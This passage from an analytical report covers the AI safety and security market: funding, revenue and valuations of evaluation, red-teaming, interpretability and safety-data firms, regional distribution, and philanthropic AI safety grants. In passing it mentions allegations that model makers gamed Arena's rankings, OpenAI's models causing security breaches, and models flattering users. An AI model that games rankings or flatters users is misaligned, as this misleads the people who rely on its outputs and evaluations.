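Only part of this investment depends on demand for testing. LangChain began with free software for connecting language models to data and tools. It advertises speed as well as control, and a customer could buy LangSmith just to deploy agents faster. LangChain says that Workday, which sells personnel software, cut its deployment time for a new agent from five months to under a day.

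Braintrust, which tests AI applications and monitors them after launch, raised $80 million in February 2026, according to New Market Pitch. Patronus AI and Giskard also sell evaluations.

Arena sells mainly to the laboratories, which buy analyses of its users' votes. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' revenue, says in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* that laboratories pay by the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use. Arena launched this service in September 2025. Its annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

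Arena describes the $100 million as annual recurring revenue (ARR), but its chief executive acknowledges that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue doesn't recur as subscription revenue would. The figure is equivalent to about $8.3 million a month. If Arena's revenue rose evenly from December to June, it earned about $32.5 million in those six months. Sacra notes that this income depends on how actively laboratories are testing and releasing models.

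Investors' valuation of Arena has nonetheless risen quickly. Arena raised $100 million in its first round, in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, which included the new money and was nearly triple the previous one, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

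The January valuation was about 57 times annualised revenue, and the October one was at most 31 times. At a multiple of 31, LangChain's $3 billion valuation would imply revenue of about $97 million. Its actual revenue could well be lower, because investors usually pay a higher multiple for subscription revenue than for income that customers can stop at any time.

Sacra estimates that Design Arena reached $60 million of annualised revenue in July. Like Arena, it gives consumers a free product and sells private evaluations and preference data to laboratories. A few large customers provide most of Design Arena's revenue, so losing one could noticeably shrink this market. The Next Web nevertheless writes that Arena has no direct competitor left, since Yupp, a startup with a similar service, closed in March after raising $33 million.

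Much of what these two companies sell is information about quality. Arena has since begun to measure whether answers are factually correct, and in October it released an "Alignment Index", which measures how far AI departs from human values in real use. The index is closer to what safety researchers mean by evaluation, but Arena hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from it.

Arena also takes money from companies whose models it ranks. In April 2025, competitors published a paper alleging that Arena's partnerships with some model makers had helped those companies game the rankings. Arena vehemently denied this, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*.

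### Red-teaming

A laboratory can hire experts to attack a model for a few weeks before release and report which attacks worked. Automated red-teaming is better suited to a subscription because software can repeat the attacks each time the customer changes its product.

Gray Swan, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells automated attacks and runs a contest in which more than 15,000 researchers and security professionals compete to break models. The contest, also called Arena but unrelated to the ranking company, has produced over a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train both its attack software and its guardrail. The company's revenue would be hard to divide between red-teaming, data and guardrails because the same contest supplies all three.

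In May 2026, Gray Swan raised $40 million. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's own announcement, reports more than 20 customers. It also reports that its work is cited in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which laboratories describe how they tested a model, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The citations are good evidence that important buyers use Gray Swan's tests, but a business with so few customers is small unless each pays a great deal. Haize Labs, which automates similar tests, reportedly raised money at a valuation of around $100 million in an older round, according to New Market Pitch.

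RunSybil also raised $40 million in 2026, two months before Gray Swan. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, describes RunSybil's product as AI agents that hack company software to find weaknesses. That is AI for security, so counting both deals as "AI red-teaming" would mix two markets and double the total.

### The $1.36 billion figure for red-teaming services

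New Market Pitch's *What is the latest update in the AI safety market?* puts the market for red-teaming services at $1.36 billion in 2024 and treats this as proof that companies will pay for hands-on safety testing. It names no source, but the figure and its 29% growth rate match those in The Business Research Company's *AI Red Teaming Services Global Market Report 2025*, which costs $4,490 for one user.

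The publisher defines the market as testing AI systems for weaknesses, harmful behaviour and unfairness. It divides the market into 25 specific services, none of which has AI in its name. They include penetration tests of networks and mobile apps, simulated phishing and ransomware attacks, and cybersecurity training. Of the 20 companies it lists as major players, only Mindgard focuses mainly on testing AI. The others include the four largest accountancy firms, Google, Microsoft and the defence company BAE Systems. In its overview, the publisher doesn't explain how it estimated these companies' red-teaming revenue or how it reached the total.

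A rough check also suggests that the figure is too high for tests of AI systems alone. If 20 customers each paid Gray Swan $1 million a year, which is a generous assumption, the company would earn $20 million. The market would need 68 companies of that size to reach $1.36 billion, its supposed size two years ago.

Other publishers have estimates for markets with similar names.

| Source | What it counts | Size in 2024 |
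|---|---|---|
| The Business Research Company | AI red-teaming services | $1.36 billion |
| Technavio | Software for AI red-teaming | $1.58 billion |
| 360iResearch | Continuous automated red-teaming | $0.49 billion |
| *Global Red Teaming Service Market Insights* | Red-teaming of all kinds, in Europe and China only | $2.58 billion |

The figure from 360iResearch's *Continuous Automated Red Teaming Market* covers software that attacks a company's defences continuously instead of testing them once a year, and the targets need not be AI systems. *Global Red Teaming Service Market Insights, Forecast to 2030* covers traditional red-teaming, worth $1.49 billion in Europe and $1.09 billion in China, and also lists Deloitte, IBM, PwC, EY and KPMG among the main sellers. Traditional work by these firms could therefore account for the whole $1.36 billion, with none of it coming from tests of language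 models.

The estimates also fit poorly with their publishers' figures for the AI TRiSM market. The Business Research Company puts that market at $2.49 billion in 2024, and its estimate for red-teaming services equals 55% of that. Technavio's estimate for red-teaming software equals 82% of the AI TRiSM market that its own forecast implies. Either share would leave little room for the governance, monitoring and guardrail products that make up most of the category.

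The Business Research Company's *AI Red Teaming Services Global Market Report 2026* still puts the 2025 total at $1.75 billion, exactly what the previous edition had predicted, and gives a total of $2.26 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is 80% of what Gartner expects buyers to spend on securing AI in every form. The $1.36 billion is best treated as an estimate of general security testing sold under an AI label. Paid test attacks on AI models themselves probably made up a small fraction of it.

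### Interpretability

A language model turns each question into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times to produce an answer. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to a concept or a habit, such as flattering the user. A customer could then watch for the pattern while the model runs, or weaken it by retraining the model.

Goodfire is the best-funded company in this business. According to New Market Pitch, it raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its investors include Juniper Ventures, and Anthropic invested earlier. New Market Pitch acknowledges that interpretability is hard to sell to ordinary companies, so the valuation mostly reflects what investors hope Goodfire will become.

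OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times the startup's February valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that its leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. A price above $5 billion would also exceed the combined price of the six AI and identity security acquisitions with known prices, about $3.6 billion. But OpenAI had only explored the purchase, and even a completed deal would reveal little about Goodfire's sales.

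### Funding from 2023 to 2026

The rounds described above for LangChain, Arena, Goodfire, Braintrust and Gray Swan show how fast investment has grown.

| Year | Total | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 million | LangChain |
| 2024 | $25 million | LangChain |
| 2025 | $275 million | LangChain, LMArena, Goodfire |
| 2026 | $920 million | All five |

The table exaggerates the growth because it covers companies that became prominent by raising large rounds in 2026. It also omits Yupp's $33 million and earlier rounds raised by Braintrust and Gray Swan. Still, the 2026 total is more than three times the $275 million raised in 2025, and a few missing seed rounds would not change that ratio much.

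The roughly $617 million counted earlier, which companies securing AI raised in 2026 rounds, includes none of this $920 million. There is a good case for including Gray Swan, Braintrust and Goodfire, since the narrow definition covers testing, and they would bring the total to $887 million. Adding Arena would then make it $1.24 billion, and adding LangChain as well would make it $1.54 billion. Whether Arena belongs depends on whether ranking models by preference counts as AI safety, and whether LangChain belongs depends on whether helping companies run agents does.

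New Market Pitch's funding list also leaves out Goodfire, although the publisher describes Goodfire's February round as a sign of money flowing into AI safety. Excluding LMArena, the list totals $123.3 million for January to March 2026, which is too small to include that round.

### Safety data, and the share nobody reports

Laboratories buy much of their training data from companies that recruit people to write answers and grade them. Scale AI pays its workers per labelling task. Mercor charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs, according to Sacra. If a doctor needs 15 minutes to write a safe answer to a dangerous medical question, the answer costs $15 to $50, and a set of 1,000 costs $15,000 to $50,000. Laboratories can also have a model write such examples, and this synthetic data often involves only computing time and no sale.

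Three suppliers, Handshake, Mercor and Scale AI, together have an estimated $4.5 billion in annual revenue, more than Gartner's forecast for all spending on securing AI in 2026. Handshake is a careers network that also recruits people to train AI. Its annualised revenue from that work rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion in April, according to The Next Web. Mercor's passed $1 billion earlier in the year, and Sacra estimates that it reached $2 billion by June. Sacra's estimate for Scale AI is $1.5 billion, though it may describe an earlier period.

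Most of this work makes models more capable. For example, a programmer who grades code teaches the model to write better code. Safety work is hard to separate from the rest because the same people often do both under the same contract. When a doctor corrects a wrong dose in a model's answer, the model becomes both safer and better at medicine. The laboratory may also decide only after delivery whether to use a set of attack records to train a model, build a filter or test the next version. A supplier would therefore have to ask its customers how they used the data before it could report its safety revenue.

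The size of this business therefore depends on an assumed share. The table uses 2% and 10%, which are illustrations and not estimates.

| Supplier | Annualised revenue | Safety work at 2% | Safety work at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2.0 billion | $40 million | $200 million |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion | $30 million | $150 million |
| Handshake | $1.0 billion | $20 million | $100 million |
| Total | $4.5 billion | $90 million | $450 million |

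If safety accounts for 2% of the suppliers' revenue, the safety data business is slightly smaller than Arena. At 10%, it is more than four times Arena's size and close to Gartner's figure of $508 million for AI application security. Surge AI, another large supplier, would add $20 million to $100 million if it earned $1 billion a year, which is also an assumption. Counting every correction that makes a model more reliable might raise the share to 50%, which would give the three companies alone $2.25 billion of safety revenue.

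The size of the business also depends on whether it is measured by sales or by gross value added, which excludes the cost of bought-in goods and services. Suppliers pay much of their revenue to the people who do the work, and many of those people are contractors, whose fees count as bought-in services. If contractors received 70% of the revenue and suppliers bought nothing else, sales of $90 million to $450 million would produce $27 million to $135 million of gross value added.

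These amounts also can't simply be added to a laboratory's spending on evaluations, because both may come from the same budget. Arena's chief executive says his company competes with Mercor, Surge and Scale AI "for the same dollar". If a laboratory moved $10 million from Mercor to Arena, the evaluation business would appear to grow, though total spending would stay the same.

### Tests that donors and taxpayers fund

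In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on its premises to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. METR and Transluce are non-profits, while Goodfire is an investor-backed company. Suppose each organisation did $500,000 worth of work, and OpenAI paid Apollo and Goodfire while donors funded the other two. Company revenue would then total $1 million, although OpenAI had received $2 million worth of testing.

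Government testing is missing from the totals for the same reason. Evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute produce no sales, even though a private firm would have charged for them. Government spending on testing enters the market only when an institute hires a company to do some of the work. Free government tests may also reduce how much testing laboratories buy.

Researchers differ on whether to count this activity. DSIT's study of British assurance excluded such organisations, but The Business Research Company counts "grants, or donations" as revenue and lists Mitre, a non-profit that works for the American government, as a major player. Two studies could therefore reach different totals for the same tests even if neither made a counting error.

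Arena is an example of a noncommercial activity that became a business. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and ran on grants and donations, so its early rankings added nothing to commercial revenue. Part of the rise from zero to $100 million reflects new services for laboratories, but those services depend on a public ranking that laboratories already used.

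Visitors to Arena still do most of the work unpaid. By June 2026 they had cast 82 million votes according to Sacra, or just over 10 million according to The Next Web. If each vote took a minute and Arena paid Mercor's lowest rate of $60 an hour, the votes would have cost $82 million by Sacra's count or just over $10 million by The Next Web's. Ordinary workers would cost less than Mercor's experts, but Arena's revenue doesn't include the value of this labour.

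## Where are the companies based?

Many companies that secure AI are hard to assign to one country, because they keep engineers in Tel Aviv or London, register in Delaware and sell from New York. Arena is easier to assign because it grew out of a university project in California and sells mostly to American laboratories.

No public dataset compares the United States, Israel and Europe by the number of companies that secure AI, the money they raise and the prices buyers pay for them. The closest is New Market Pitch's *Cybersecurity Startup Funding 2025-2026*, which lists 96 companies from all areas of cybersecurity that announced funding between July 2025 and June 2026. The totals below are sums of its deals by region. Most of the Middle Eastern companies are Israeli.

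| Region | Companies | Raised | Share of money | Average round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 55 | $2.98 billion | 71% | $54 million |
| Middle East | 20 | $866 million | 21% | $43 million |
| Europe | 14 | $222 million | 5% | $16 million |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | $103 million | 2% | $17 million |
| Latin America | 1 | $12 million | Under 1% | $12 million |

Without each region's largest round, the average falls to $42 million in North America, $32 million in the Middle East and $12 million in Europe.

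These shares are rough. In a separate analysis of funding from January to April 2026, New Market Pitch gives North America 93.3% of the money and counts one Middle Eastern deal, but its deal list for the same months puts North America's share at 63% and includes six Middle Eastern deals. Smaller trackers can mislead even more. NeuronFeed's *AI Security startups (2026)* lists only four companies, three of them Israeli, and only one of the four, Noma Security, mainly secures AI.

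Israel's share looks larger among companies that secure AI than in cybersecurity as a whole. Zenity and Rein Security, both Israeli, raised $150 million, or 24% of the roughly $617 million that such companies raised in the 2026 rounds counted earlier. Neo and Dante Security are probably Israeli too, since Israeli business news outlets reported both rounds (Globes, *Neo Security raises $100m to secure AI agents*, 2026; Orbach, *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*, 2026). Including them brings Israel's share to 42%.

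Acquisitions show a similar pattern. At least five of the 17 acquired companies in the earlier table began in Israel (Zenity, Oasis, Entro, Aim and Prompt), and two came from Europe (Lakera in Zurich and CalypsoAI in Dublin). Most of the others were American. The three Israeli companies with known prices sold for a combined $1.9 billion, just over half of the $3.6 billion total for the six deals with known prices. Oasis, which only partly belongs in this market, accounts for $1 billion of the $1.9 billion.

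### Why headquarters mislead

VC Cafe's *Why Israeli Unicorns Are Built in America* (2026) separates three decisions a startup has to make: where to register its parent company, where its managers will work and where its engineers will build the product. A company registered in Delaware can have most of its staff in Tel Aviv and no sales office in the United States.

Delaware attracts founders because American investors and acquirers know its company law. An American tax rule can also benefit early shareholders, but only if a US company originally issued their shares. Moving the parent company to the US later may therefore not secure the same benefit. VC Cafe quotes one investor who objects that the rule mainly helps people who pay American taxes, which may not include founders who stay in Israel.

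Only 52% of the Israeli startups founded in 2025 registered in Israel, according to CTech's *Half of Israel’s new startups now incorporate in the US*. A survey of about 460 startups found a similar share, 55%, down from 80% in 2022 (Cyprus Mail's *Startups leaving Israel to incorporate abroad amid easier US rules*, 2025). The shift began in 2023, when the Israeli government tried to overhaul the courts, and continued during the war in Gaza.

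Defining a company's location by its headquarters can cut Israel's total by more than half. Israeli technology companies raised $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm IVC in Jewish News' *Israeli tech funding jumps 52% despite geopolitical turmoil*. VC Cafe, also citing IVC, reports that 57.9% of the money went to companies with headquarters outside Israel. If both figures cover the same companies, a database that sorts by headquarters would count only $3.2 billion for Israel.

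Staff have moved less than headquarters. *The State of High Tech 2026* (Israel Innovation Authority, 2026) uses employees' LinkedIn profiles to estimate that 62% of the staff of private Israeli technology companies worked in Israel in March 2026, down from 69% in 2019. Among senior executives, 65% were in Israel and 23% in the United States.

Noma Security could count as either Israeli or American. Its founders, Niv Braun and Alon Tron, met in an Israeli military intelligence unit, and the company has a development centre in Tel Aviv and offices in the United States, CTech reports. Startupim's database entry *Noma Security* lists an Israeli company number, while the company's press release *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant* (2026) has a New York dateline. The company number doesn't show where the parent company is registered, because an American parent would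 normally employ its Tel Aviv engineers through an Israeli subsidiary with its own number.

Sources differ on Noma's headcount. CTech reports 40 employees at the time of its $100 million round in July 2025, and Startupim reports 68 in August. Globes' *AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m* reports that the round valued the company at $400 million, citing unnamed sources.

Zenity's main research and engineering centre is in Tel Aviv, and it runs sales and operations from New York, according to Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million*. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding to build the security layer* (2026) calls the company Israeli, but it would count as American if companies were classified by where their sales leadership is based.

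New Market Pitch's deal list has the same problem. It places Tenzai, which uses AI for penetration testing, in North America, but the Israeli news site Ynet describes Tenzai as an Israeli startup. Moving Tenzai's $75 million round to the Middle East would raise that region's total to $941 million.

The most successful companies are especially likely to end up in the United States. Founders from Israel built 70% of their unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) in the United States, compared with 42% for founders from Europe, according to figures from the data company Dealroom cited by VC Cafe. Those shares don't apply to ordinary startups, because moving to the United States may make it easier for a company to reach that valuation.

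### San Francisco and other American centres

Regional totals for North America don't separate the San Francisco Bay Area from other American centres. In figures for all startups, San Francisco, New York and Boston ranked ahead of Israel in 2025 (The Australian Jewish News' *Startup Nation Record exports and exits despite structural concerns*), and Los Angeles ranked behind it (Israel Innovation Authority). These figures are a poor guide to AI security because the AI laboratories dominate them. According to KPMG (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second. The two San Francisco companies' rounds made up a third of the world's venture capital in the first half of 2026.

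Companies that test models have a strong reason to be near the laboratories. A red-teaming company may have only 20 customers, and the largest are likely to be in San Francisco. Some of the work also happens in person. Goodfire and three other organisations, for example, agreed to carry out assessments on OpenAI's premises. Former laboratory staff also start companies, as OpenAI's first security hire did with RunSybil.

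Investors are another attraction. Juniper Ventures, for example, is based in San Francisco, according to DNV. Several of the largest buyers of AI security startups, including Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Fortinet, have their headquarters in nearby Silicon Valley.

A company that sells guardrails to banks has less need to be near the AI laboratories and may do better in New York, near its customers. Universities create other centres, such as Pittsburgh, where Gray Swan came out of Carnegie Mellon. Gray Swan still sells to the main laboratories. F5, which is buying Zenity, is in Seattle.

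### Israel's security industry

Israel had a large cybersecurity industry before there was demand for chatbot security. Startup Nation Central's *Israel's Cybersecurity Sector Surges, Secures 40% of US Funding Total* (2025) counted 505 cybersecurity companies in 2024, up from 272 ten years earlier. They made up 7% of Israel's technology companies but attracted 38% of the investment.

The "40%" in the title means Israeli cybersecurity companies raised 40% as much as American ones in 2024. Startup Nation Central is a non-profit that promotes Israeli technology. The comparison may count some money twice if the American total includes companies that Israelis founded and registered in Delaware. In New Market Pitch's deals, Middle Eastern companies raised 29% as much as North American ones.

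Estimates of investment in Israeli cybersecurity companies in 2025 vary widely. *The State of the Cyber Nation 2025* (Salom, 2026) reports $5.1 billion in 136 rounds, up from $4.03 billion in 89 rounds in 2024. Salom works for YL Ventures, which invests in Israeli cybersecurity. IVC and the conference organiser Cybertech put the total at $8.27 billion, according to Ynet's *Israeli cyber booms in a banner year*. The sources probably used different definitions of an Israeli company or of investment.

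Little of this money went to securing AI, though the category led at the seed stage. Twelve Israeli companies in "security for AI" raised seed rounds in 2025, up from eight in 2024, according to Ynet's *Record $4.4B flows into Israeli cybersecurity as global VCs outpace locals*. They made up about one in six of the 75 cybersecurity seed rounds in Salom's final count. If each had raised the average seed round of $9.5 million, the twelve would have raised about $114 million together, or 2% of Israel's cybersecurity total.

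Military service helps explain why Israel produces so many founders. Most Jewish Israelis are conscripted at 18, and technology units such as Unit 8200, which collects electronic intelligence, choose recruits with technical ability. These recruits learn to attack and defend real networks, and they meet future co-founders, as Noma's founders did. Cyera's chief technology officer also served in Unit 8200, according to Fortune (2026).

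Many founders have started companies before. Repeat founders accounted for 39% of Israeli technology funding rounds in the first half of 2026 (Ynet's *Israeli tech sees bigger funding rounds, fewer deals*). Salom argues that they make fewer early mistakes and raise larger sums sooner. Other founders learned the business as employees of security companies. Dante's founders were executives at Imperva, an older company, and Tenzai's worked at Guardicore, another startup.

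Specialist funds such as YL Ventures, Glilot Capital and Cyberstarts know the security executives who might become a startup's first customers. They increasingly share deals with foreign investors. In a "split seed", an American fund and an Israeli cybersecurity fund invest equal amounts. Salom counted 14 split seeds in 2025. That year, foreign funds took part in more seed rounds than Israeli funds for the first time, 46 compared with 37.

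Israeli security companies have also become buyers, acquiring 12 Israeli startups in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Funding of Israeli Cybersecurity Soars to Record Levels* (2025). The Israeli deals that year included Cato Networks' purchase of Aim. Arnon (2026) argues in *The Wiz effect* that Google's purchase of Wiz has encouraged investors to back larger companies with many products. Aim and Prompt, however, were sold before either could grow into such a company.

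### London, Zurich and other European centres

The best European data is from the UK. DSIT found that, of the 66 companies that secure AI and operate in the UK, 32 (48%) have their headquarters there and 25 (38%) in the United States. Four have headquarters in Ireland, two in Israel, and one each in Romania, India and France.

These percentages cover only companies with identifiable activity in the UK, not the world market. The researchers found 108 companies that clearly offered to secure AI and kept the 66 that met this condition. An American startup without a British branch was therefore left out, even if it sold to British customers.

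Of the 66 companies, 39 (59%) are registered in London and another 11 in the rest of South East England. A registered address can be an accountant's office, so it doesn't show where engineers work. DSIT reports a similar pattern among AI assurance suppliers, with 47% to 69% in London and smaller groups in the South East, Scotland and the North West. Companies in London are close to government and to banks, which are important customers. Advai, which tests AI systems, works with the Ministry of Defence and the AI Security Institute. A research group can start a company elsewhere, as with Mindgard, the Lancaster University spin-out.

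The 14 British specialist companies in DSIT's study had 277 employees between them, not many more than Zenity has alone. Some British work is now American-owned. The American startup Protect AI took over huntr, a British service that pays people for finding software flaws, and launched it as an AI bug bounty platform in 2023. Palo Alto Networks then bought Protect AI.

Zurich's best-known company in this market is Lakera, which makes guardrails and now belongs to the Israeli firm Check Point. Aikido Security in Belgium and GitGuardian in France together raised half of the money that went to European companies on New Market Pitch's list, but neither mainly secures AI. Aikido secures software, and GitGuardian finds exposed passwords and keys.

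### Does regulation give Europe an advantage?

Sellers of market reports often credit European rules with helping European suppliers. GII Research, for example, writes that Europe's strict data protection rules foster its AI governance market. GII also credits regulation for North America's lead, so this explanation doesn't distinguish the two regions.

North American companies raised 93.5% of the money in AI governance in early 2026, and no European company announced a qualifying round, according to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI governance market?*. Customers buy AI governance software largely to comply with the law, so if strict rules gave European companies an advantage, it should be clearest in this category. However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 13 deals, so one large European round could change the result, and the publisher's other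 regional figures contradict one another.

The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in Europe, wherever they are based, so it can create customers for American vendors of compliance software. New Market Pitch's *AI Governance Startup Funding 2025-2026* includes Delve, a North American company that raised $32 million for AI agents that collect evidence of compliance.

There is no sign so far in the funding data that regulation has given Europe's software startups a lead. The data can't show whether Europe's auditors and advisers have benefited, because an audit firm in Paris or Berlin can grow on its clients' fees without raising venture capital.

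### China and the rest of Asia

English-language data covers Asia poorly. New Market Pitch's cybersecurity list has six deals in Asia-Pacific, and just over half the money in those deals went to one Indian identity-verification company, IDfy. The list includes only deals supported by a company announcement, a press release or a report in a major news outlet. A researcher who searches in English will miss many deals reported only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

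A broader count of AI companies suggests how large the gap could be. Using PitchBook data, Israel Innovation Authority (2024) counted 886 American, 93 British and 73 Israeli companies that built generative AI models for particular fields. China wasn't in the top three, so the count found no more than 73 Chinese companies. Such a low number is hard to believe, because China came second to the United States among developers of general models.

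Venture data would also miss AI security products that China's large technology companies build for themselves or sell with their cloud services. A low Asian share of recorded funding is therefore weak evidence that Asian companies spend little on securing AI.

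## How does commercial money compare with philanthropic spending on AI safety?

Venture databases leave out most research on preventing AI catastrophes because donors fund it without receiving shares. In 2025 donors committed roughly $510–570 million to AI safety, which here means research, policy and training intended to reduce serious harm from AI. Recorded investment in companies that meet the narrow definition was about the same. In 2026 donors are on course to commit $1.3–1.8 billion, more than those companies are known to have raised. Commercial investment is many times larger than philanthropic funding only if it counts general security companies.

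### How much donors have given

Little money went to AI safety until recently. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites earlier estimates of about $9 million in total AI safety spending in 2017, and $40 million in 2019 from donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI work reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. AI safety took about a third of the $1 billion or more that it directed in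 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

The best source for the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the non-profit funding platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November 2026. The table uses its figures and notes.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351–409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0–250 |
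| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60–200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30–100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 60–100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29–34 | 63–64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 25–40 |
| Five smaller funders | 24 | 18–42 |
| Total | 509–572 | 1,301–1,841 |

Coefficient reported the lower figure for its 2025 spending. Manifund calculated the higher one by adding up two public grant lists, one of which covers several kinds of global catastrophic risk. For 2026, the low column repeats the 2025 amount where a funder has said only what it hopes to give. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, published a goal of directing $200 million in 2026 but has since taken the page down. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million, but that amount also covers animal welfare.

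The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $34.3 million in 2025, of which about $29 million was for AI and most of the rest for biosecurity and smaller causes. Its main round for 2026 came to $63.1 million, partly because Moskovitz joined as a second funder with $29.0 million.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety spending is the hardest to estimate. The non-profit, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". That programme covers the safety of models, but also defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. By November the Foundation had published no list of recipients, so the low column counts its giving as zero, while Manifund expects $250 million. Some of its other AI giving has little to do with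 safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets to explore how AI could help them.

Records for earlier years are less complete. Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund together gave at most about $240 million in 2024. Several other funders have no published figure for that year. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, gave AI safety about $32 million in half a year, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, one writer's dataset of events in the field. The grants stopped when FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money.

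### Promises, payments and double counting

Most of the figures above are commitments, which donors may pay over several years. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Both grants count in full towards the 2026 figure, although together they average about $58 million a year.

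Philanthropic funders can commit much more money than they have paid out. Manifund cites a September 2026 Inside Philanthropy report that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million of grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million. If Coefficient paid half of every grant in the year of the commitment and half in the next, it would pay about $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026. Its actual payment schedule is not public.

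Adding up announcements also risks counting the same grant twice. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, reported more than $30 million of commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all already in the table. Another supporter, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient. The same dollar could therefore appear in the records of Coefficient, Georgetown and FAR.AI.

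The table leaves out BlueDot Impact for the same reason. BlueDot has given about $9 million to people moving into AI safety and biosecurity, but Coefficient is one of its main backers. The table still has other overlaps. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, which is also in the table. Manifund thinks such repeats don't change the overall picture, and the known ones are small compared with Coefficient's total.

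Some entries in *Trace*, Manifund's grants database, are guesses. It lists $25 million from the Tactical Opportunities Fund for 2026, but Manifund expects $40 million in its bulletin. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels in *Trace* and that totals for funders that don't report any are estimates. *Announcing Trace* put all recorded AI safety funding since 2003 at $2.8 billion in August 2026. By November the total was $3.5 billion, and some of the increase must come from older grants that Manifund had only just found.

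### The ratio under each definition

Venture rounds can fairly be compared with grant commitments because startups, like grantees, raise money in one year and spend it over several. The narrow totals are those calculated earlier from New Market Pitch's list and individual rounds, with Goodfire added to both years. They exclude Arena and LangChain. The first row includes only Goodfire and Gray Swan, two companies that have known funding rounds and have published research relevant to catastrophic risk.

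| Companies included | Venture funding, 2025 | Per $1 of grants | Venture funding, 2026 | Per $1 of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire and Gray Swan | $50 million | $0.09–$0.10 | $190 million | $0.10–$0.15 |
| Narrow definition | $594 million | $1.04–$1.17 | $887 million | $0.48–$0.68 |
| Wide definition | $6.34 billion | $11–$12 | No comparable total | |

In 2025, investors put in about as much as grantmakers under the narrow definition and about 12 times as much under the wide one. The closest 2026 figure to the wide definition is Crunchbase's $10.6 billion for all security and privacy startups in the first half of the year, six to eight times the grants expected for the whole year. But that figure includes many companies that sell nothing for AI, so it isn't comparable with the $6.34 billion.

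The narrow ratio fell in 2026 even though investment rose, mainly because Coefficient increased its grants. That increase accounts for between half and four fifths of the total growth in grants, so a decision by one couple's foundation can change the ratio more than a year of startup funding does.

The narrow venture figures are also less complete than the grant figures, and the claim that philanthropy is now larger is based only on recorded rounds. New Market Pitch's list has 116 fewer deals for 2025 than Momentum Cyber's count of AI security financings. If all 116 fit the narrow definition and averaged $5 million each, investors would have put in about $2 for every $1 of grants.

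Companies can spend money from both customers and investors. Gartner's figures for spending on securing AI are roughly three times the grants committed in 2025, and one and a half to two times those expected in 2026. Sales and venture funding can't simply be added together, because some of the same money appears in both.

### What the two kinds of money pay for

Suppose Plover, the invented guardrail company, spends its $25 million round on salespeople ($10 million), product engineers ($10 million) and research into new attacks ($5 million). The whole round counts as AI safety funding in a venture capital total, but only a fifth of it pays for research. Plover may keep the results secret to preserve an advantage over competitors. Its investors also expect a profit, so Plover will drop any research that customers won't eventually pay for.

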